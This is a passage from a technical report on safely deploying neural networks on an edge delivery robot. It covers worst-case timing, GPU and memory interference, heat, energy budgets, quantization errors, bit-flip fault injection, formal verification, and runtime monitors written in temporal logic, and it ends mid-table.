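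Researchers have simplified both the code and the processor to obtain actual bounds. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) generates predictable C code and analyzes it for Patmos, a processor with special caches designed to make timing analysis easier. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to code for aircraft. Its tool, ACETONE, turns a trained network into plain C, and a second tool computes a bound for each layer. For an image classifier based on the GoogLeNet design, the bounds added up to 29 billion cycles on one core and 26.8 billion on four. The gain was only 8% because two early layers that do not run in parallel took most of the time.

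Aït-Aïssa and colleagues then ran the code on a real four-core chip, and the measured times added up to 2.42 billion cycles on one core and 2.22 billion on four. At a clock speed of 1.2 GHz, for example, 2.22 billion cycles would take nearly two seconds, far too long for the robot's detector. We can't tell from these measurements how tight the bounds are, because the analysis tool did not support that chip and computed the bounds for a different one. The bounds also account for interference between cores only by adding a margin. In the measurements, loading the input took 3.4 times as long when four cores did it at once. Another layer took about twice as long as usual in one run out of ten, so a test with fewer runs could easily have missed the slowdown.

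*MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor designed to avoid interference. Each core works only in its own small memory, and a separate management core moves data to and from the main memory on a timetable fixed in advance. The timetable must allow for the main memory's slowest response, and it rules out networks that do less work on easy images. An eight-core version on an FPGA takes about 4.33 s to multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices.

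For the delivery robot, static analysis is most useful on the microcontroller. Its program only compares a few numbers before it stops the motors, so a tight bound is realistic.

### Why GPUs with shared memory are harder

A bound for the person detector is much harder to obtain. *RTGPU* (2025) lists several causes of varying GPU times, including uninterruptible data transfers, programs running on the GPU at the same time, and shared caches and buses. Researchers have made progress on some of them. *GCAPS* (2024) presents what it describes as the first formal analysis of worst-case response times under the standard driver for NVIDIA's Tegra chips, which lets programs take turns on the GPU. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (Zhang, Cui and He, 2026) bounds the total time of a GPU task that consists of many dependent steps. But this bound is only as reliable as the times for the individual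 steps, which depend on how other programs are using the memory.

*PairSight* (2026) approximates the time T for one step of a network as follows:

T ≈ T_compute + N_miss × (L_base + Q_shared)

T_compute is the time the arithmetic takes, N_miss is the number of accesses that go to the shared cache and memory, L_base is the normal delay of each access, and Q_shared is the extra time each access spends queueing behind other programs' requests. Giving each program its own GPU cores does not remove the queue. Engineers can measure the other terms by running the program alone on the board, but the queueing time may depend on programs that nobody has written yet.

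Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, measured this delay on the DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer whose main processor and GPU share one memory, as on a Jetson. While a language model ran on the GPU, routine robot tasks on the main processor, such as mapping obstacles, took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long. The same test showed no slowdown on a server whose GPU has its own memory. The language model reads about 15 GB from memory to generate one word fragment, roughly ten times as much as any of the robot tasks moves in one cycle. Restricting the model to a sixth of the GPU's cores hardly helped. The computer also has no counters that show how much memory traffic each program causes.

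Zhang and Ma's scheduler pauses the language model between layers when a robot task is at risk of missing its deadline. It kept missed deadlines within a target of 2%. For a task that runs ten times a second, 2% means one miss every five seconds on average, so the scheduler suits tasks that can tolerate misses that often. The delivery robot's image monitor also runs on the main processor. A similar slowdown would increase its 50 ms to between 85 and 125 ms and use up most of the reserve in the worst case.

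### One network on two processors

Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran the image classifier MobileNetV2 on the GPU and on the main processor (CPU) of the same board, a Jetson Orin Nano Super. The time limit was 100 ms per image, based on a medical device that works at 10 Hz. A stress program loaded the CPU to several levels. In the combined test, the CPU was 75% loaded and the memory half full while the board also handled four Bluetooth connections and wrote to disk. Each condition had ten trials of 500 inferences.

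| Load | GPU, mean | CPU, mean | CPU, P99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 ms | 14.5 ms | 18.6 ms |
| CPU 25% | about 10.6 ms | 33.4 ms | 111.4 ms |
| CPU 50% | about 10.6 ms | 57.8 ms | 115.8 ms |
| CPU 75% | about 10.6 ms | 73.7 ms | 122.1 ms |
| CPU 100% | about 10.6 ms | 70.9 ms | 117.0 ms |
| Combined | 10.6 ms | 104.0 ms | 165.1 ms |

The GPU's P99 stayed at 10.9 ms throughout. Swami also checked whether load changed the answers, counting an output as unstable if any class's probability moved by more than 0.05 from its value without load. None of the 107,500 outputs was unstable, and the largest shift was at most 0.025. A test of accuracy alone would have passed both versions, even though the CPU version's average latency exceeded the time limit under the combined load.

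The row for 25% load is the most useful for setting limits. The P99 is already above 100 ms there, although the mean of 33.4 ms leaves two thirds of that time free. Heavier CPU load more than doubled the mean but barely changed the P99. This is probably because even a light load makes some runs wait for a processor core.

Swami acknowledges that the two versions differ in more than the processor. They also use different software (TensorRT and ONNX Runtime) and different precision (16-bit and 32-bit numbers), and the GPU times include preparing the image while the CPU times do not. The 9.8-fold gap in mean time under the combined load therefore cannot be attributed to the GPU's isolation alone. The rise from 14.5 to 104.0 ms on the CPU is stronger evidence because only the load changed.

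The steady GPU times come from a small network that kept the GPU busy for only about a tenth of each cycle. In *Seeing at the Edge*, Liao, Kondle and colleagues (2026) tested a larger model, which describes images in words, on the same type of board. With every CPU core busy, the model generated text 8.3% more slowly on the GPU and 41.5% more slowly on the CPU. Moving a model to the GPU therefore avoids most of the slowdown caused by CPU load.

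### Dividing a GPU between programs

Swami also reports that up to four other programs on the GPU had no effect, but doesn't give their timings. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) found serious interference on a Jetson Orin Nano. They first found the highest rate at which each of six networks met every deadline. Then they ran one network at that rate, gradually sped up a second, and counted the first one's missed deadlines. The two studies' results probably differ because Martín and colleagues ran the GPU at its limit. The delivery robot's detector needs the GPU nearly all the time, so its situation is closer to their test than to Swami's.

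Martín and colleagues also tried Green Contexts, an NVIDIA feature that reserves groups of GPU cores for each program. On the Orin Nano, the isolation still failed even though each network had half the cores to itself. The two networks together drew about 20 W, the most the board supports, and the GPU's clock repeatedly fell to about half its maximum speed. They repeated the test on the larger AGX Orin, with the same number of cores per network and the clock fixed at the Orin Nano's top speed. The isolation was then nearly ideal, which suggests that the networks on the smaller board had been competing for power.

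Green Contexts do not divide the memory, so the queueing delay remains. Dividing the cores also permanently slows inference. With half the Orin Nano's cores, MobileNetV2's highest reliable rate fell from 134 to 79 images a second, and a much larger network's fell from 33 to 18. With a similar slowdown, the robot's detector would need 170–180 ms per image. The robot's total reaction time would rise to about 0.9 s, well over the budget that the division was meant to help it meet.

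### Heat and lower clock speeds

To measure how heat slows a chip, Liao and colleagues ran their model for 30 minutes at a time on a Raspberry Pi 5 with a fan, in a room at about 20 °C. The Pi's main processor reached its temperature limit after 14 to 17 minutes, and the model ended up running about 24% slower. On an attached accelerator, the model did not slow down. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) reports that an older Raspberry Pi 4 without a fan ran a fruit detector for half an hour at an ambient temperature of 21 °C and never got hotter than 53 °C. Whether a board overheats therefore depends heavily on the workload. If the delivery robot's detector became 24% slower, it would take about 132 ms per image, just over its 125 ms limit.

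Hot surroundings make the problem worse. *ThermE* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026) reports a test of a language model on an AGX Orin in a chamber at 48 °C. Clock speeds held steady for 22 minutes, then the chip lowered the GPU's clock speed by 6.7%. Later in the 150-minute run, the model took 2.43 times as long to start its answer, and the clock recovered only after a restart. The main processor and the GPU also heat each other. For every degree the main processor warmed from its own work, the GPU warmed by 0.72 °C. Moving a monitor from the GPU to the main processor therefore frees GPU time but removes only part of the heat.

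In a simple model, a chip's temperature settles at the air temperature plus power times thermal resistance. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (Roy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to simulate a robot with a sealed, sun-heated computer. At 25 W and 2 °C per watt, the chip settles 50 °C above the air temperature. It slows down at 90 °C, which it reaches when the air is at 40 °C. With the largest detector always on, the simulated robot went up to 12.5 s without a timely result at an air temperature of 45 °C, and up to 91 s at 55 °C. The deadline was strict, since even a cool chip missed it about half the time with that detector.

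Roy and colleagues also limited how often the large detector could run. A limit tuned for 45 °C kept the chip from slowing down at that temperature, but at 55 °C the chip was slowed 31% of the time. By the same formula, a chip in an office at 21 °C would settle at 71 °C. The delivery robot is probably safe unless someone blocks its vents. Its timing tests should still take place in the warmest corridor it will use and continue until the chip's temperature levels off.

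Engineers can also lower the clock speed to save power. *Pagoda* (Prashanthi S. K., Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a language network on the AGX Orin took 1,919 ms per batch at 62.2 W, and 16,677 ms at 15.6 W in a much slower mode. As with the ESP32 and the Arduino, the lower-power mode used more energy, about 260 joules per batch instead of 119. *CucumberVision at the Edge* shows the same effect on an Orin Nano, where switching from the 15 W to the 7 W mode lengthened a run from 183 to 446 s and raised the energy per cucumber from 42 to 73 joules.

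Smaller, targeted reductions work better. Bartoli and colleagues lowered the voltage of an STM32N6 microcontroller and slowed its accelerator by 20%, but left the main processor's clock unchanged. For one of their networks, the whole process took 5% longer and used 25% less energy. *Joint Memory Frequency and Computing Frequency Scaling for Energy-efficient DNN Inference* (2025) adjusted the memory and processor clocks together under a deadline of 0.2 s, which saved 10% of the energy for one network and 23% for another on an older Jetson.

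Changing the delivery robot's power mode also changes its safe speed. If the 7 W mode slowed the detector as much as it slowed the cucumber system, each image would take about 244 ms and the robot could drive at no more than 1.15 m/s. The power manager must therefore lower the speed limit before it switches modes.

### The energy budget

The battery holds 100 Wh, so an eight-hour shift allows an average draw of 12.5 W. If the GPU module averages 7 W, the motors 3.5 W, and the camera, radio and microcontroller 1 W together, they use 92 Wh over the shift. An image monitor that uses 50 mJ per image at ten images a second draws 0.5 W, or another 4 Wh. A second such monitor would use the remaining 4 Wh and leave no margin for battery ageing. At 80% of its original capacity, the battery would last 6 hours and 40 minutes with one monitor.

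The result depends on where engineers measure the power. Liao and colleagues found that the Jetson's built-in sensor showed only about 76% of the power the board drew from its supply. A reading of 0.5 W might therefore mean an actual draw of 0.66 W, or 5.3 Wh per shift. Published figures are a rough guide at best, since Almeida and colleagues found that studies of small devices measure energy so differently that their results are hard to compare directly.

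Putting the monitor on its own board would avoid competition for time and memory but would use more power. The Raspberry Pi 5 that Liao and colleagues tested, with its accelerator attached, drew at least 4 W when idle. Idling for eight hours would therefore use at least 32 Wh, nearly a third of the robot's battery.

Duty cycling, which means running a component only part of the time, saves energy. If the monitor checks every fifth image, it draws 0.1 W and saves 3.2 Wh per shift, but a problem that begins just after a check can go unnoticed for half a second, while the robot rolls 0.75 m. A smeared lens will still be there at the next check, but a flash of glare that lasts three images has a 40% chance of falling between checks. Running the monitor for 10 s and then switching it off for 40 s saves the same energy, but the robot could travel 60 m unmonitored.

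It is safer to reduce the checks only when the robot is moving slowly. At 0.5 m/s, the speed formula allows a reaction time of 3.4 s, so two checks a second are plenty. The earlier requirement for handling a silent image monitor already limits the robot to this speed.

### Peak memory

The memory limit should apply to peak use, because average use does not show whether everything fits at the busiest moment. Suppose the GPU module has 8 GB, shared between the main processor and the GPU. The operating system takes 1.5 GB, the driving program and its map 2.5 GB, the detector 1.5 GB and the image monitor 1 GB, which leaves 1.5 GB free. If an update loads a new detector of the same size while the old one is still running, the memory is full. Any further request could make the operating system start swapping, which would stall the detector. The robot should therefore load updates only when parked,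 and engineers should measure memory use during restarts and updates as well as normal driving.

A program can also have the operating system keep its data in memory permanently. This stops the system from swapping out the detector's data, but leaves less memory for everything else.

On a microcontroller, engineers can often calculate peak memory use before the program runs. ACETONE, for example, reserves the space for each layer's output in advance. Some of its multi-core methods run copies of the same layer on more than one core, which saves time but uses more memory. Two networks that run one after the other can share the space for their intermediate results, but each still needs room for its weights. If both sets of weights do not fit in memory at once, the chip has to reload them from slower storage for every image, and the reaction-time budget has to include the reloading time.

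## Checking the model that runs on the chip

The delivery robot's engineers trained the person detector on a workstation and measured its accuracy there, but the robot runs a different program. A conversion tool has reduced the model's numbers to 8 bits, and the engineers may have pruned the network by removing connections that seem to matter little. A compiler has then merged and reordered operations to suit the GPU. If the chip lacks an operation, such as a particular activation function, something else has to replace it. Any of these changes can alter the outputs, so the workstation results apply to the robot only if someone shows that both versions behave alike.

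### How conversion goes wrong

Quantization turns each number x into an integer. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, give the usual formula:

integer = clamp(round(x / s) + z)

Here s is the step between neighboring values, z shifts the zero point, and "clamp" limits results to the available range, such as −128 to 127. Small values round to zero if the step is too large, and large values are clamped if it is too small. Engineers choose the step by calibration, in which they run sample inputs through the network and record the range of values in each layer.

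No single step size works for the fruit detector in *CucumberVision at the Edge*, because its last layer puts box coordinates, from 0 to 640, in the same block of numbers as confidence scores, from 0 to 1. The coordinates forced the step up to 7.71, so even a confidence of 0.85 was rounded to zero and the 8-bit detector found nothing in any image. Better calibration could not have fixed this, because a score of 0.85 survives rounding only if the step is below about 1.7, and 255 steps have to be at least 2.5 wide to reach 640. Leaving the last part of the network in 32-bit numbers restored the detections. On a Raspberry Pi 4, the repaired version took 1,406 ms per image and the broken one took 793 ms, so the broken version would have looked better in a test of speed alone.

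*Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which an 8-bit detector gave a class score of zero at all 8,400 positions in the image. The cause remained unknown. Calibration can also do damage that is harder to notice. In *Moving Like a Human* (2026), which tracks people from the air on very low-power hardware, converting a detector to 8 bits lowered its average precision from 70.2% to 69.4% with a suitable calibration method, but to 36.1% with the same weights and the software library's default method.

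Some errors are unrelated to the number of bits. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) reports a model that lost 3.24 percentage points on a Jetson with 16-bit numbers, while the other models lost less than 0.4. The paper attributes the loss to an operation that resamples the image. The converted operation ran without an error message, but it probably used a different convention for corners or borders, which shifted the result by a fraction of a cell. Only a separate test of the 16-bit version made it possible to rule out 8-bit rounding as the cause. The robot's engineers should also test each stage separately, comparing outputs first with 32-bit numbers on the robot's own software, then with 16 bits, and then with 8.

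A model's output can change on the device even at the 32-bit stage. On the Raspberry Pi, the cucumber detector's boxes matched those from a laptop almost perfectly, but its outlines of the fruit overlapped the laptop's by only 82% on average and 45% in the worst case. The average error in measured length did not reveal this difference, since it was smaller on the Pi (0.82 cm) than on the laptop (0.98 cm).

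### Counting disagreements

The basic test is to run the original model on the workstation and the converted one on the robot's GPU module, with the same stored images. Each version should prepare the images itself, because a different resizing routine may be part of the problem. At 100 ms per image, 10,000 images take about 17 minutes, so the engineers can repeat the test after every update.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) sorts the results by which of the two models, original or converted, is right. The change in accuracy is the number of inputs that only the converted model gets right minus the number that only the original gets right, divided by the total number of inputs. Both counts can be large and still cancel out. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports that converting a small language model to 8-bit form changed 5.0% of its answers, but its accuracy only went from 49.6%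 to 49.5%.

Suppose the robot's engineers collect 10,000 images, of which 500 show people in low light. The detector gets an image right if it finds every person in it and nothing else.

| Result | 500 images of people in low light | 9,500 other images |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 463 | 9,190 |
| Only the original right | 17 | 30 |
| Only the converted version right | 2 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 18 | 250 |

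Overall accuracy falls from 97.00% to 96.85%, and the whole net loss is in low light. Many engineers would accept a drop of 0.15 percentage points, but if all the low-light errors are missed people, the misses there rise from 20 to 35 and the dangerous miss rate rises from 4% to 7%.

Using the same images for both versions also makes the evidence stronger. If the conversion did no harm in low light, new misses and new finds would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 17 to 2 would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. If each version were instead tested on a different set of 500 images, with 20 misses in one set and 35 in the other, chance would produce a gap that large about 4 times in 100. Both calculations assume independent images, and ten pictures of the same person on the same walk are not independent. *CucumberVision at the Edge* had 50 images of only seven cucumbers, so it calculated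 its uncertainty by resampling cucumbers instead of images. The robot's engineers should likewise treat each encounter with a person as one unit.

The engineers then sort the disagreements by hazard. A newly missed person belongs to H-1, in which the robot cannot stop in time. So does a person whom the converted detector finds only at 1.2 m instead of 2 m, so the test needs whole approaches as well as single images. A new false detection belongs to H-2, because the robot may brake and block an escape route. Within H-1, the engineers count separately the cases that the hazard analysis identified as difficult, such as dark coats, glass doors and people on the floor. They should set a limit for each case before they see the results, and collect enough examples to check it. If the detector misses nobody in thirty images of people on the floor, its miss rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.

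Counting disagreements between the original model and its converted copy cannot reveal what both miss. *AegisBench* (2026) tested an uncompressed detector, trained on aerial search-and-rescue images, on 300 real night pictures. The detector found 2 of 759 people. A converted copy could have missed at most two more, so the comparison would have looked excellent. The engineers therefore need to limit the miss rate itself as well as its increase after conversion.

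A single score for how similar the two models' outputs are is a risky substitute for this counting, because the score can be high even when the model fails often. *Proxy Metrics Can Hide Downstream Collapse* (2026) shows this with an 8-bit model that outlines cells in microscope images. The group of images with the highest similarity score, 0.972 out of 1, was the second worst in practice, because the model outlined no cells in 24 of 33 images. Another group scored 0.963 and had no such failures in 47 images.

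### What compression does to rare and dangerous cases

The concern that averages hide this kind of damage goes back to Hooker and others in 2020. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that pruning and quantization can cause many errors on a small group of under-represented examples while barely changing overall accuracy.

*MCAQ-YOLO* (2025) reports that quantizing a detector to 3–6 bits reduced its mean average precision by 15–18% for people but only 4–6% for helmets, which are rigid and vary less in shape. This is a problem for a robot that has to avoid people, because detecting people matters more than detecting helmets.

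Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, trained one large detector and two small ones on 70,000 driving images, then converted all three to 8-bit precision. The large detector's mean average precision fell from 59.5% to 45.6%, while the small ones fell from about 53% to 50%. Conversion took the large model from best to worst, so engineers should choose between models only after converting them. Karjol and Hanna attribute one small model's robustness to its being trained to imitate the large one. But the other small model, trained in the ordinary way, lost almost the same share of its original score (5.8%, compared with 5.6%), so size is a likelier explanation.

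The study emphasizes that the imitating model raised 44% fewer false alarms than the large one after conversion. Missed objects matter more for H-1, and conversion reduced the share of objects found from 55% to about 42% for the large model and from 48% to 42% for both small ones. The results for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists cover only the 32-bit models, so the study does not show how the additional misses were divided among these groups. The tests ran on a desktop graphics card instead of an edge device.

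A ship detector for satellites behaved similarly in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026). After conversion, the detector was as precise as before, but the share of ships it found fell by about 8 percentage points. The converted version gave lower confidence scores than the original to three quarters of the ships that both found, so more ships fell below the threshold for reporting a detection. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 recovered most of these ships but caused more false alarms. This is the first remedy to try on the delivery robot because it adds no computing time. The engineers then have to repeat the H-2 count, because more false alarms mean more unnecessary stops.

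Degraded images may widen the gap between the two versions. *Recti-Q* (2026) found that quantized vision models for robots can stay accurate on clean images but become less robust when the images change. A good test set therefore includes degraded images. In *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025) used noise, blur, low contrast and compression artifacts, and also tried including such images in the calibration.

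The compression method also matters. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) found that removing half of a speech recognizer's weights more than doubled the gap in errors between Black and Asian speakers, while 4-bit quantization changed the gaps between groups much less. Not every study finds that rare cases suffer most. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) reports that moderately compressed language models kept rare and common facts at similar rates, and describes earlier findings as mixed or even contradictory. Nobody can therefore predict from the compression method alone whether the robot will stop detecting people in dark coats, which is a good reason to count how many it misses after compression.

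### Random bit errors

A correctly converted model can still change after installation if a stored bit flips from 0 to 1 or back. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) attributes such flips to neutrons from cosmic rays, traces of radioactive material in the chip, and disturbances within the memory, which low voltage and small circuits make worse. The paper cites an estimate that a network with more than 10 million parameters has a 10% chance of at least one flip in a month. It also cites a per-bit rate that implies about 24% for 10 million 8-bit weights, so these figures are rough. Either figure would make flips routine in a fleet of 100 robots.

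A bit flip in a weight affects every image until the robot reloads the model, while a flip in an activation (an intermediate result) normally affects one image.

The damage depends on the number format and on which bit flips. Take a weight of 0.5. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and 23 hold the fraction. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by less than a ten-millionth, but flipping the highest exponent bit turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm the network's other values. With 8-bit integers and a step of 0.01, the chip stores the same weight as 50. Flipping the lowest bit gives 0.51, flipping the sign bit gives −0.78, and no flip can take the weight outside −1.28 to 1.27. This helps explain why several studies that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues review found integer formats more robust. But averages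 over random flips can hide a few critical bits. One of those studies made an 8-bit image classifier malfunction by changing 13 selected bits out of 93 million.

In a fault-injection campaign, engineers deliberately introduce such errors into a test copy and watch what happens. They first record the outputs without faults. Then they decide where the faults occur, which bits they affect, and whether faults accumulate or the test starts afresh each time. After each injection they run a set of images and classify the result as no change, a wrong output without warning (called silent data corruption), or a crash. The number of injections determines the margin of error e:

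e = t × √[p(1 − p)(N − n) / (n(N − 1))]

N is the number of possible faults, n the number injected, p the share expected to cause a failure, and t a constant, about 2.58 for 99% confidence. With 80 million bits and the most cautious value, p = 0.5, about 16,600 injections give a margin of one percentage point. If the robot's detector processes 100 images after each injection, the campaign takes about 46 hours. A one-point margin is enough to compare layers, but not to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000.

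Fault-injection campaigns vary widely in their assumptions. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) selects weights or activations at random and flips one bit in each, choosing the lowest bit, a higher one, the sign bit or any bit. In one setting, *AFarePart* (2025), an earlier framework by the same group, gives each of the lowest four bits in a 16-bit number a 20% chance of flipping. About 59% of all numbers then contain an error, whereas in nature perhaps one bit flips a month. Such a test can rank designs by robustness, but it cannot estimate how often a robot would fail.

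### Fault studies on two small devices

In *SPINE*, Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues (2026) tested three tiny networks on a Cortex-M3 microcontroller, which is in the same class as many safety controllers. The networks have 840 to 3,744 weights and sort satellite images into six types of land cover. Each network came in an 8-bit version and two 4-bit versions, a "packed" one that stores two weights per byte and an "unpacked" one that stores one. The researchers flipped random bits in one layer, one at a time, and ran all the images after each flip until a prediction changed. They then recorded the failure, restored the weights and started again, until they had 100 wrong predictions for each layer.

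The layers nearest the input were the most vulnerable to bit flips. Packed weights tolerated fewer flips than unpacked ones because they have no unused bits where a flip would be harmless. But an unpacked network takes up twice as much memory and would collect about twice as many flips in the same time, which may cancel much of its advantage in operation.

The most surprising result is that flips in the low bits caused most of the silent errors in SPINE. Debnath and colleagues expect flips in the high bits and the sign bit to do the most harm, as most earlier work found. In SPINE, flips in the sign bit of 8-bit weights tended to crash the program, which is easier to notice than a silent error. The two findings are based on different measures, since SPINE counts any changed prediction as a failure, however small the loss of accuracy. Guimarães and colleagues do not explain why a changed weight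 should crash a program that mainly multiplies and adds, so the crashes may be specific to their code. For now, engineers should not rely on studies of other hardware to justify protecting only the high bits.

In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) exposed a USB plug-in accelerator to brief electromagnetic disturbances in 1,536 trials, with three image classifiers and 512 images per trial.

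| Outcome | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No measurable change in accuracy | 736 | 48% |
| Small loss of accuracy | 109 | 7% |
| Collapse that lasts until the model is reloaded | 378 | 25% |
| Device hangs or disconnects | 313 | 20% |

The collapses are the most dangerous outcome. Accuracy fell below 5%, but the stick kept returning answers as usual. In 12 of the 22 collapses examined in detail, it gave the same answer for every image. On the delivery robot, that answer might be "no person". Reloading the model restored normal accuracy every time.

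The stick was about as vulnerable when idle. Collapses followed 190 of 768 disturbances before the classifier started work and 188 of 768 while it was running. Checking the model only when the robot loads it would therefore miss later damage, which monitors would have to catch during operation. These rates don't measure how often collapses occur in normal use, because the researchers chose a sensitive spot on the chip and strong disturbances. They also tested only one stick and ran no equally long series without disturbances for comparison.

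### What a proof covers

Testing covers only the inputs tried. Formal verification mathematically proves a statement about every input in a region, for example that the outputs of the original and quantized models never differ by more than a certain amount.

Debbas and colleagues calculate such bounds by enclosing all possible values in a geometric shape and following it through the network. At each rounding step they enlarge the shape to contain every possible result. They tested ten networks from ACAS Xu, a system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, at 6, 8 and 10 bits. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. When each input could vary by up to 0.012 either way from one test point, the guaranteed range for the difference between the outputs was 1.4 wide on average and took about a tenth of a second to calculate. An older method gave a range of 8.5. When the inputs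 could vary by up to 0.102, the range was 706 wide, compared with 435 for the older method.

Most of that growth probably comes from the method, not from quantization. At a variation of 0.074, the new bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although 10-bit rounding is much finer. Exact methods avoid this looseness but struggle with larger networks. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that checking simple linear properties of a quantized network is NP-complete, as it is for a network with exact numbers, so no known method is fast in every case, and using fewer bits does not remove the difficulty. A network that takes a modest 320-by-320 color image has 307,200 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu. There is also no formula for "a person in a dark coat", so even a perfect verifier could only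 prove something narrower, such as that small changes to a given picture do not remove a detection.

A proof may also assume different arithmetic from the chip's. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that verifiers treat the model's arithmetic as exact over the real numbers, while chips round after each operation. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 in 32-bit floating point, because the format cannot represent the intermediate sum, but 1 in 64-bit. The order of operations can also change the result, and a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

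Szász and colleagues fooled every verifier they tested by building networks that detect such rounding differences and change their behavior on a particular system. In a network that isn't built to do this, rounding differences should matter mainly when two answers are almost tied. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) reports from tests on image classifiers that quantization errors are rare and hard to predict, but significant when they occur.

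Integer arithmetic can avoid the floating-point problem, because adding integers in a different order gives the same sum as long as nothing overflows. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point numbers, which are integers with a fixed scale, as a possible way to get proofs that hold on the device. But the whole network has to use them. Leaving the last part in 32-bit floating-point numbers, which fixed the cucumber detector, would bring the problem back.

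On the delivery robot, a proof would be realistic for a small integer network on the microcontroller, such as one that estimates wheel slip from four or five sensor readings. The proof would hold only while the weights in memory matched the ones the engineers had verified. For the person detector, the low-light count is the more useful evidence, and at a 7% miss rate the engineers should not release the converted version.

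## Writing monitors for rules that can be stated exactly

Even a carefully tested detector can freeze or send its results late, and the driving program can fail to act on those results. Engineers can describe these failures exactly with a few signals and time limits, so a small program can check for them while the robot drives.

### From a loss scenario to a monitor

*STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) describes a workflow that starts from STPA loss scenarios. For each cause of an unsafe control action, analysts write a constraint on one component, turn it into a condition that a program can check, and place the monitor where the cause would arise. Data monitors check values from sensors and other controllers, network monitors check messages between components, and functional monitors check whether a controller's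 outputs fit its inputs.

One example is a car's emergency braking system. One controller applies the brakes and sends a status signal to a separate speed controller, which should then release the throttle. In one loss scenario, the speed controller keeps accelerating while the car brakes. The analysis gives three possible causes, each with its own condition.

| Cause | Condition to monitor | Type and place |
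|---|---|---|
| The speed controller ignores the status signal | Whenever the status signals braking, the throttle is off | Functional, at the speed controller |
| The status signal arrives late | The time between two messages stays below a limit | Network |
| The braking controller brakes without updating its status | Whenever the car slows sharply, the status signals braking | Functional, at the braking controller |

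Gautham and colleagues then simulated such faults. When the status signal was wrong, the gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 m after 4 s, below the safe minimum of 2.4 m. The monitor at the braking controller raised an alarm much earlier. The other two raised none, because the messages arrived on time and the speed controller responded correctly to the status it received. In another simulation, extra messages on the car's network delayed the distance measurements. The network monitor detected this first, and a functional monitor at the braking controller detected the consequences later.

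These results support placing monitors close to the cause. However, the injected faults came from the same loss scenarios as the monitors, so the results don't show how the monitors would perform on a fault that the analysis had missed.

For the delivery robot, the workflow leads to two rules, among others:

- Freshness rule: the newest detection is never older than 150 ms.
- Braking rule: whenever the detector reports a person within 2 m, a brake command follows within three steps of 100 ms.

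Both monitors run on the microcontroller. For the freshness rule, age is the time since the microcontroller last received a result with a new image number. Results normally arrive every 100 ms, which leaves 50 ms for small delays. Counting from the moment the camera takes the picture would cause constant alarms, because a normal result could already be 150 ms old on arrival. The earlier requirement to brake after 300 ms still applies, and the freshness rule gives a warning before that. For the braking rule, the driving program has to send the microcontroller a copy of every brake command.

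### Metric temporal logic

Metric temporal logic (MTL) is a formal language for statements about order and timing, with explicit time limits. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) defines it over a sequence of steps. At each step, every basic proposition, such as "a brake command has arrived", is either true or false. The ordinary connectives "not", "and", "or" and "implies" (→) combine propositions within a step, and four more operators connect different steps.

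| Operator | True at step t if |
|---|---|
| X p ("next") | p is true at step t + 1 |
| □[a,b] p ("always") | p is true at every step from t + a to t + b |
| ◇[a,b] p ("eventually") | p is true at one or more steps from t + a to t + b |
| p U[a,b] q ("until") | q is true at some step from t + a to t + b, and p is true at every step from t until just before it |

Let "near" mean that the detector reports a person within 2 m, and "brake" that the microcontroller has received a brake command. The braking rule is then:

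□(near → ◇[0,3] brake)

A □ without limits means "at every step from now on". A monitor can detect a violation of such a rule, but it can't confirm that the robot will always follow it, because the robot might break it later.

The freshness rule needs a finer clock, since 150 ms is one and a half steps. With ticks of 10 ms, and "new" for the arrival of a result with a new image number, it becomes:

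□ O[0,15] new

O ("once") is the past counterpart of ◇, so the formula requires that at every tick a new result has arrived within the last 15 ticks. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) recommends past operators for monitoring because they depend only on current and earlier values. If the detector freezes just after sending a result, the monitor raises its alarm after 160 ms, by which time the robot has rolled 24 cm.

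### Why the braking rule reports too late

The braking rule looks forward, which causes a problem. Suppose the driving program stalls and sends its brake command too late.

| Step | Near | Brake | Verdict on the report at step 2 | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | – | 0 |
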